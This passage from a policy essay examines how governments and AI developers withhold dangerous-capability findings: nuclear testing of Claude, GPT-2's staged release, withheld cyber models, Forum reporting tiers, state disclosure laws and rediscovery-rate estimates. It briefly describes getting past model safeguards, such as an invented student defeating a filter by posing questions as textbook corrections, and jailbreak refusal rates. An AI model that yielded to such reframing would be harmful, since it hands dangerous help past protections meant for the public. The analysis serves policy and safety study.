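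Secrecy therefore suits test material better than findings. Test writers know who has a copy, and a customer can't recover the questions by using the model. The NNSA can also reuse the questions on each new version of Claude, provided they stay out of companies' training data. A finding about one version soon loses its value. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, two months after the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet.

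A rival company could also use the finding to decide whether it needs a nuclear filter, and Congress could use it to decide whether to require testing. Anthropic's post gives the classifier's score but not Claude's. Without the finding, the company and Congress know that Anthropic built a safeguard, but they don't know how serious a danger it guards against.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping even the score secret for a while. If the NNSA announced that Claude was usually right about warheads, a foreign weapons programme would know it could trust the answers. The physicists who withheld the graphite measurement in 1940 worried about helping a foreign programme in a similar way. But the argument is strongest before the company installs its safeguards, and it weakens once the company withdraws the model. At that point, the government could have published a short result and kept the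 questions secret for the next test.

### Extending the arrangement to other companies

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Those developers are free to ignore the offer, and a filter on a company's servers can't screen conversations with open-weight models that people run on their own hardware.

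Classified testing spread to other companies in 2026 through a different agency. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, these allow tests in classified environments and build on earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* says developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards. The agreements cover national-security risks in general.

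In early 2026, a dispute over military use of Claude put Anthropic's partnership in doubt. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the model, and the company refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. If the partnership ended, Anthropic could presumably keep running its classifier, but it would have no one to grade a new model's answers.

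### Could it work for biology?

In biology, much of the danger comes from published knowledge. Experts tried to get dangerous help from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release to the public. They said it was very good at combining published research, sometimes from several fields, but weaker at anything that needed a new approach, according to Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for the model. An agency could keep its own list of worrying combinations secret, but other biologists could read the same papers and draw up a similar list.

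Anthropic could also evaluate the model's answers without the government. It hired experts to question a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards. In a separate trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan a catastrophe, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model was not capable enough to help create new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It was less sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, so it applied real-time filters.

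Anthropic published these conclusions but held back some of the test material. Its summary of another trial, for example, doesn't name the virus, calling it only "challenging (but published)". A similar split between published conclusions and withheld material would have made sense for the nuclear tests. Another of Anthropic's system cards gives less than a page to radiological and nuclear risks and several pages to biology.

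Publishing the conclusions lets outsiders challenge them. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's assessment of a later model and recommends that the company develop new tests with third parties, expand the tests that involve people and commission independent risk assessments. The reviewers could hardly have done this if the government had classified the assessment.

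The NNSA's indirect list is still worth copying for biology. Officials who know about past weapons programmes, or have intelligence about current ones, could tell a company which lines of questioning worry them without saying why. But such a list would cover only a small part of the problem, and false alarms would be a bigger nuisance than in the nuclear case because so many researchers have good reasons to ask about viruses. Anthropic already lets some approved users of Mythos Preview bypass its biology filters.

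### Could it work for cyber capabilities?

Classification fits cyber tests best when the systems under attack belong to the government. In June 2026 an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested a Mythos model on highly secure government systems, and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours (*Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, Associated Press, via NDTV). This time the company supplied the skill and the government supplied the systems. The government has good reason to classify the list of flaws, because it has to fix them.

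The general finding became public anyway. Senator Mark Warner told a committee hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, and said he had heard this from the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The unnamed official made a milder claim, that finding a flaw within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time. Without the details, the public could not judge which account was more accurate.

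Agencies have less to offer with commercial software. They may know of some flaws the makers have missed, and they have intelligence about foreign attackers. But AI companies often know more than agencies do about what their models can do, and agencies need the companies' cooperation to find out. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

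Other people can also discover much of this themselves. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders wrote to the government that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work.

An agency could still give companies a list of cyber risk indicators, as the NNSA did for nuclear weapons, but the list would be much harder to write because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

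## AI developers that withhold models and findings on their own

A company needs no secrecy law to keep a model or test result secret, because it can choose not to release it. AI developers have done this since at least 2019, usually because they feared someone would use the model to cause harm. Governments give much the same reason for secrecy, but a company decides under its own rules and can enforce its decision only against people who use its servers or sign its contracts.

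### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs of English. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said OpenAI would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the full model, its training data or its training code. The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse.

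OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. By withholding it, the company hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2. It had published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in February, and it followed with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). In the meantime, research partners could study the larger versions. For example, a group at Cornell tested whether readers believed the generated text, and one at the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists might use the model.

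While OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, other people were already replicating it. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a Munich undergraduate with no funding said he would release his own version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-sized model. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also held back their larger models, so voluntary restraint worked fairly well for six months.

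OpenAI was still withholding the full-sized GPT-2 when two master's students at Brown University published a replica. They had no previous experience with language models. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted another group's code and gathered their own web pages because OpenAI had not released its data. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing. They argued that because so many others could do the same, releasing their model would mainly help researchers learn to detect machine-written text.

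When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in the Cornell survey had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI noted that larger models had come out since August, but it finished the staged release to give other developers a complete example.

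It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because the lack of misuse could mean that caution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The delay could not have lasted much longer, since copying the model was cheap and soon became much cheaper. According to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), GPT-2 originally cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train, and matching it in January 2026 cost about $73.

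### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company had much more specific evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

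The model could also turn flaws into working attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Firefox flaws that the browser's makers had since fixed. Anthropic's previous best model had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one the next morning.

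Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before comparable models became common, which Anthropic's Logan Graham expected within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

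Anthropic published test scores, descriptions of several repaired flaws, and a long safety report about a model that almost nobody could use. The report, *System Card* (2026), was the first Anthropic had written for a model without a general release. Anthropic withheld the details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws because nobody had fixed them yet.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes for a number of the secret documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a document's contents, and nobody can work back from it to the document. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that text in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Until then, the hash shows that Anthropic has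 committed to a particular text, but not that the flaw is real or serious.

A month later, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Decoder. The model was finding them faster than people could check and repair them. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October it announced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

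### The restricted features of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

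According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI at first gave Astra's full cyber features only to a small group of testers, and the safeguards on the public version might block legitimate work by mistake. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later. For its earlier cyber models, it already had an access programme, which The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes as a series of identity checks with an invitation-only level at the top.

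Anthropic has since taken a similar approach. Its public Fable models are the same underlying models as its later Mythos versions, but with safeguards added, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Selling a restricted version lets ordinary customers use the model for everything else, but withholding the restricted capabilities then depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. OpenAI's previous model refused 59 per cent, but about one in 12 requests still got through Astra's safeguards.

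### Three tiers for biology tests

Companies also have to decide what to say about their tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which Anthropic offered to share its nuclear safeguards, drew up guidelines for biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from an evaluation into 18 items and three tiers. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers. Tier 3 is for the few parties who have to act on the information. A company may move some items to another tier depending on the result.

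| Tier | Item | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | What the test tries to find out |
| 1 | Scientific domain | The broad field, such as virology |
| 1 | High-level methods | The type of test, with a sample question if it is a benchmark |
| 1 | Methods for public benchmarks | The full method, if the questions are already public |
| 1 | Participant profile | The participants' training in biology and experience with AI |
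| 1 | Models tested* | Their names, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones |
| 1 | Task examples* | Harmless examples of what the model had to do |
| 1 | Analysis methodology* | How the evaluators calculated the results |
| 1 | Key findings* | Overall scores and risk levels, before and after safeguards |
| 1 | Public benchmark results | The full results |
| 1 | Limitations | Small samples, biases and similar problems |
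| 2 | Full threat models* | The detailed route by which someone could cause harm |
| 2 | In-depth methods | The detailed design, including sensitive or proprietary material |
| 2 | Detailed analysis* | What the results imply about real-world danger |
| 2 | Model enhancements* | The tools or further training that improved performance |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities* | How to get dangerous help from a particular model |
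| 3 | Training data | The data that made the model better at the biology test |
| 3 | Private datasets | Unpublished questions and other test data |

Suppose Lindgate, the invented Seattle company, recruits 60 biology students to plan how to grow a virus. Thirty use its new model and 30 use only the internet. Eighteen of the students with the model write a workable plan, compared with nine of the others. During the trial, one student discovers that the model's filters fail if she presents her questions as corrections to a school textbook.

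Under the guidelines, Lindgate would normally tell the public that it ran a controlled trial in virology with 60 students, that 18 plans worked in one group compared with nine in the other, and that writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. It would tell trusted contacts which virus it chose, which steps the model helped with most and what tools the students had. It would share the textbook trick and its marked answers only with its own engineers and perhaps a government agency. Once it had repaired the filter, or after a set period such as 12 months, it could tell more people about the trick.

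It is less clear whether Lindgate should name the model. One passage in the guidelines says a company should name a model that is already public, because outside experts could then help fix the problem. Another says the company should not publish which model it tested if the result reveals a weakness that could greatly increase the danger. If Lindgate's model is on sale and the filter still fails, the two passages conflict.

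The Forum's experts also disagreed about what companies should publish about elicitation. Many wanted them to publish the tools and further training that improved a model's performance. As a compromise, the guidelines suggest publishing the number of hours spent or the general type of tool. This would help readers judge how hard Lindgate had tried to improve performance, without letting them repeat the trial.

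The guidelines generally separate findings from test material, as the bird-flu board tried to do in 2011. But they allow a company to publish little more than an overall risk level when a model crosses a danger threshold, and some experts want it to publish more when it claims a model is safe. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid helping attackers, but health agencies outside the trusted network may learn the least about the most dangerous models.

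### What a company can do and what it lacks

A company can act quickly. Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced the restricted release six weeks later. Anthropic did not need to explain the technology to an outside official before deciding, because its own researchers had run the tests and knew how much effort had gone into them.

A developer's greatest advantage is its control of the servers. Anthropic can limit partners to one kind of work, log their queries and cut them off if they break the rules. By default, it retains user data from its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. GCHQ never had comparable control over public-key encryption.

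A company keeps this control only while the weights stay on its own machines. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Smaller secrets can leak too. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* reports that a draft announcement of Mythos became public 11 days before Anthropic was ready to publish it.

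When a company withholds a model, no legal definition determines what is too dangerous to release. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" that it applied to Astra and can rewrite it. Anthropic relied on no written threshold when it withheld Mythos Preview, and its system card says the decision did not stem from its formal safety policy. This flexibility was useful, since the policy apparently would have allowed a general release, but it also means nobody can use the policy to predict what Anthropic will withhold next.

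A security researcher whom OpenAI turns away cannot appeal to an independent body. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit objected to the lack of clear standards, firm deadlines and court review. A company's access programme can lack all three without raising the same constitutional problem, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. Anthropic suggested that an independent body combining public and private organisations might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like its own, but it kept the choice of partners for itself.

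Developers also do not have to set an end date for withholding a model or finding, whereas even a classified document must carry a date or event for its release. Anthropic set deadlines for publishing individual flaws but none for releasing Mythos Preview. Voluntary deadlines can work, since OpenAI set a date in 2019 to reconsider withholding a model and kept to it, but outsiders cannot enforce them.

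Finally, a company cannot punish outsiders who find the same thing. If one of Anthropic's partners misuses the model, Anthropic can withdraw access and perhaps sue for breach of contract. OpenAI had no such contract with the Brown students. Anthropic also had no control over other models with similar skills, and by June some open-source models were already finding bugs at a similar level, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

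### Is it marketing?

The rule against classifying information to restrain competition or hide an error does not apply to companies, and critics suspect that some companies keep secrets for those reasons.

The most common suspicion is that a company calls its model dangerous to make it sound powerful. After OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned in MIT Technology Review whether the fuss over the model had been justified. Companies now have more to gain from such claims. OpenAI regards sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and a customer who reads that a model can break into almost anything may well want to use it for their own defence.

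The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticises Anthropic's evidence, pointing out that the 244-page system card does not count or list the previously unknown flaws, or show how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. The claim of "thousands" of unknown flaws appears only in the launch announcements.

In 2019 The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding GPT-2, arguing that developers must get used to considering misuse before release, whether or not a particular model proves harmful. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepts that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but argues that Mythos was different because OpenAI had acted on a general fear, while Anthropic had found actual flaws in software that people were using. Anyone can examine the flaws that the software's makers have since fixed, including one that had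 been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

Anthropic paid those contractors, so this is not independent confirmation. The repaired flaws are better evidence, and the US official who said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems had no obvious reason to promote the model. The evidence for withholding Mythos Preview was much stronger than the evidence for withholding GPT-2, even if the announcement was also good for business. But Anthropic's model may not have been as far ahead of its rivals as the publicity implied.

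### Does withholding hide weak safety work?

A company might also withhold test results because they would reveal poor safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most developers published results from before or after they added safeguards, but not both. Readers need both to tell whether a model reliably refuses dangerous requests or is incapable of helping with them.

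The researchers showed the difference with four commercial models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both correctly answered 70 to 75 per cent of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. A company that published only the first score would have made the two models look equally risky. The researchers had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they used harmless questions as a substitute.

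Companies can reply that they now publish more than this criticism suggests. The Forum's guidelines call for risk levels both before and after safeguards. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes some tests on a version without safeguards and describes problems the company found in its own safety processes. Anthropic also let outside groups, including government organisations, test the model before the announcement. These are improvements, but they are voluntary, and an outsider without access to the model cannot check what the company left out.

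### What state laws make companies publish

Some US states have begun to set a legal minimum for disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

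The law lets a developer redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invented a danger to attract customers could be breaking the law. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

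New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also require safety disclosures while allowing redactions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

These laws make it harder for a company to hide that it has withheld something. The company still makes the first decision about what to remove, and "public safety" and "trade secrets" could cover most of the Forum's second and third tiers. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 links to an August 2026 risk report that Anthropic labels "Redacted". Readers can see that material is missing, but they have to trust the company's explanation.

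California also does not require a company to publish every test result. A large developer can summarise its tests without giving each score, and a smaller one only has to publish a basic report on matters such as the model's intended uses. If Lindgate earned less than $500 million a year, it could release its model in California without disclosing that the model had written working attacks on 31 of 50 programs.

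## How soon others find the same capability

A company can keep a model's capability secret only until somebody else finds the same capability. AI models with dangerous capabilities are too new for there to be a long record of how soon that happens. Researchers have a better record for flaws in ordinary software, which people also find independently and sometimes keep secret.

### Two studies of secret software flaws

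Governments keep some software flaws secret so that their spies and police can use them to break into other people's computers. Meanwhile, everyone who runs the software stays exposed. That may be tolerable if nobody else is likely to find the flaw for years, but it is reckless if a foreign agency will find it next month. In 2017, two teams tried to measure how likely others are to find the same flaw and got very different answers.

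In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, from a private group of researchers they call BUSBY. The exploits covered 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, under 1 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

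That average covers a wide range. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that reliably predicted how long it would stay secret. Losing a quarter in 18 months is roughly 17 per cent a year, much faster than 5.8 per cent. The rates differ probably partly because the survival figures cover only 127 of the exploits and leave out, for example, flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code.

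In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used software makers' records of reported flaws. They counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. They included only flaws that the makers rated high or critical, apart from some medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
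|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct the paper's first version, which gave rates of 15 to 20 per cent, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but some of those labels marked repeated reports from Google's own automatic testing system. They then checked the labels by hand and removed any flaw that only one party had found.

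Other people rediscovered and reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws within three months of each flaw's first report.

The two teams counted different things. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could exploit, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that people with that aim look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who report what they find. Google and Mozilla offer rewards for reports, so many people search the same code at the same time. If anything, Herr and colleagues probably underestimated the rediscovery rate, because few people bother to report a flaw once the maker has fixed it.

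Neither study could count rediscoveries that stayed secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out this problem with the RAND figures in The Intercept (2017). RAND compared BUSBY's collection with flaws that became public, but critics of government stockpiles worry about flaws that other governments and criminals are also hiding. The same problem arises with AI, because a rival laboratory that finds a dangerous capability may say nothing. The world knows that others rediscovered GCHQ's secret encryption method only because they published it.

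A publicly sold AI model is more like Chrome than BUSBY's collection, because many people can examine it with similar tools. An unreleased model is closer to BUSBY's collection, at least until another company builds a similar one.

### From ten testers to two hundred

Suppose Lindgate, the invented Seattle company, keeps quiet about its model's skill at writing attacks, and each outsider who tests the model has a 1 per cent chance of discovering the skill in a given month. If ten outsiders work independently, the chance that they all miss it that month is 0.99^10, or about 90.4 per cent. The chance that at least one discovers it is therefore about 9.6 per cent.

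In general, if each of N independent testers has a chance p of making the finding in a month, the chance that someone does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1 per cent, it grows like this:

| Time | 10 testers | 200 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 months | 26.0% | 99.8% |
| 6 months | 45.3% | Over 99.9% |

If Lindgate gives ten outside groups access before release, it has about an even chance of keeping the secret for seven months. If it then sells the model to 200 capable customers, it will probably lose the secret in the first month.

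The formula assumes that testers succeed or fail independently, but real testers read the same papers and use the same tools. Suppose all 200 customers use one popular toolkit. In any month there is a one-in-ten chance that the toolkit is good enough to reveal the skill, and if it is, each customer has a one-in-ten chance of noticing. Each customer's overall chance is still 1 per cent. But the chance that anybody succeeds that month is now only about 10 per cent, because nine times out of ten the toolkit isn't good enough and everybody fails.

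When the toolkit does work, about 20 customers find the skill in the same month. An official who had seen no rediscovery for half a year might think the secret was safe just before these customers found it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, similarly went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014.

When a skill is hard to elicit, fewer testers have a real chance of finding it. If 190 of the 200 customers try only simple prompts that never reveal the skill, the other ten have the same 9.6 per cent chance as before. Limits on computing have a similar effect. UK AISI measures a model's use of computing in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. When it limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of the six longest tasks in one set of cyber tests on every attempt.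 Without the limit, it solved all six on every attempt. A tester with little computing could have honestly reported that the model was unreliable at the sixth task.

Safeguards lower p. If a filter cuts each customer's monthly chance of finding the skill from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of the 200 finds it in the first month falls from 87 to 18 per cent, but the chance over a year is still 91 per cent. If one customer finds a way past the filter and shares it, everyone's chance goes back up at once.

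An announcement can raise p because it tells people where to look. Herr and colleagues noticed this effect in software. Anyone following two well-known researchers in 2017 could have guessed that a particular Microsoft security program had more flaws to find, so later discoveries of flaws in it were not strictly independent. If Lindgate announced that its model could write attacks, and the chance for each of ten testers rose to 5 per cent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them confirmed it within a month. Keeping a capability's existence secret therefore has some value, even if an announcement would contain no instructions.

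### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The clearest recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026. UK AISI tests models' cyber skills on simulated computer networks called ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish UK AISI's cyber test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could also finish the test, in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported this result and noted that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing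 faster than expected.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. A model with a 30 per cent success rate would still succeed in two or fewer of ten attempts about 38 per cent of the time.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports UK AISI's later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large in Anthropic's favour would appear by chance nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic may therefore have kept a real lead.

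OpenAI almost certainly began training GPT-5.5 long before Anthropic announced its results. A secrecy order on Anthropic's findings would not have delayed GPT-5.5, because OpenAI did not need them. Both companies were improving their models' general skills, such as programming, which also help with cyberattacks.

AI models were improving fast enough that different developers were likely to reach the same capability at about the same time. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. It measured length by the time a human expert would need and required the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The institute cautions that it had only six tasks of eight hours or more,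 and few measurements of how long people take on them.

These results also do not show how dangerous the shared capability is. The ranges had no defenders watching the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the test began with the attacker already inside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

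Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It describes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet caused no catastrophe when it was released. This is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions. But GPT-5.5 may have caused little harm because its safeguards worked or because few criminals had learned to use it well, and either of those could change.

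### Smaller models and open weights

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that OpenAI's model was generally available, unlike Anthropic's Mythos. He also linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he called just as good, although it needed more scaffolding (the prompts and software built around a model to guide its work) from the user.

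How much small models lower the barrier depends on the help they get. Suppose a researcher uses Anthropic's description of a repaired flaw to find the page of old code that contained it, then asks a small model what is wrong with that page. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise the flaw when given the right page, but Mythos Preview had to find that page among millions of lines. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and no hint, and count their false alarms.

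A result that depends on scaffolding can still spread quickly, because once someone has built the tools, as in the study of Windows flaws, others can use them without the same skill.

The barriers fall further when a developer publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities. No company can then filter or limit its use, so both p and N rise. The important date is therefore when an open-weight model catches up with the one a company is withholding. In Mythos Preview's case, some open-source models were reportedly finding bugs at a similar level by June.

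UK AISI's trend gives a rough way to estimate the lag. If an open-weight model can manage tasks only a quarter as long as the leading closed model can, it is two doublings behind. At the pace measured in February, its successors would reach the leader's current level in a little over nine months, if open-weight developers improve as fast as everyone else. The closed models would have improved further by then, but the relevant date for a secrecy order is when others reach the capability it covers.

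### What others have to find again

Anthropic's experience involves at least three kinds of secret, and they last for different lengths of time.

| Secret | What another party needs | How soon others may find it |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | A comparable model and a good test | Less than a month in the case of GPT-5.5 |
| How to elicit it | Skill, tools and a computing budget | Until someone builds or shares similar tools |
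| A specific flaw | A search of the same software | About 6 to 22 per cent a year for most software in the 2017 studies |

Once a competitor sells a similar model, the existence of a capability is harder to keep secret than a test score or the method for eliciting it. The method can stay secret longer because people who know a model has the capability may still fail to get the same performance from it. The method is also more useful to an attacker than a test score. But the testers who need it to check a finding are the people most likely to work it out themselves.

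An individual flaw may stay secret for years, but the 2017 rates come from a time when people did most of the searching with older tools. If thousands of people now use the same model to inspect the same program, they may find many of the same flaws. For example, somebody else had already reported one of the three browser flaws in *SEC-bench Pro*.

Small differences in the rediscovery rate matter when the number of flaws is large. Anthropic and its partners had reported 10,000 serious flaws by May, and an attacker may need only one of them. If others rediscovered these flaws at the 90-day rate in BUSBY's data, they would find about 90 within three months. At Chrome's rate they would find about 950, and at Android's about 2,000. These figures are not forecasts.

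The 2017 rates are for software flaws, so they can't be used to estimate how soon others would find a recipe in another field, such as a procedure for making a virus. Anyone can inspect code on a computer, but a laboratory procedure may need months of practice and materials that few people can buy. A reliable recipe could therefore remain rare even after it became common knowledge that a biological capability exists.

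### What a few months can buy

Even if a rival will find the same capability in six months, the delay may be worth having, but it protects people only if somebody uses it to make repairs. Suppose Lindgate privately tells the makers of all 31 programs that its model can attack, and they repair eight a month. After three months, only seven are still exposed. If Lindgate says nothing, all 31 are exposed when the next model arrives.

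Ablon and Bogart describe a difficulty with this argument. If software has a great many flaws, repairing one does little good because an attacker can find another. If flaws are very rare, other people are unlikely to find the same one, so the repair is less urgent. A spy agency can therefore argue for keeping its stockpile in either case. Others reply that any chance of an enemy finding the same flaw is too high when the consequences could be severe.

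AI may strengthen the case for fixing software flaws. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, defenders who start early and quickly fix everything the first model finds would leave much less for the second. CSIS reports that in a US government competition, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

But Mythos Preview was already finding flaws faster than people were fixing them, so people may not be able to use all the time they gain. Attackers can also keep using a patched flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

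BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit, whereas Mythos Preview could produce an attack overnight. After an attacker finds a flaw, defenders may now have one night before an attack is ready, instead of about three weeks.

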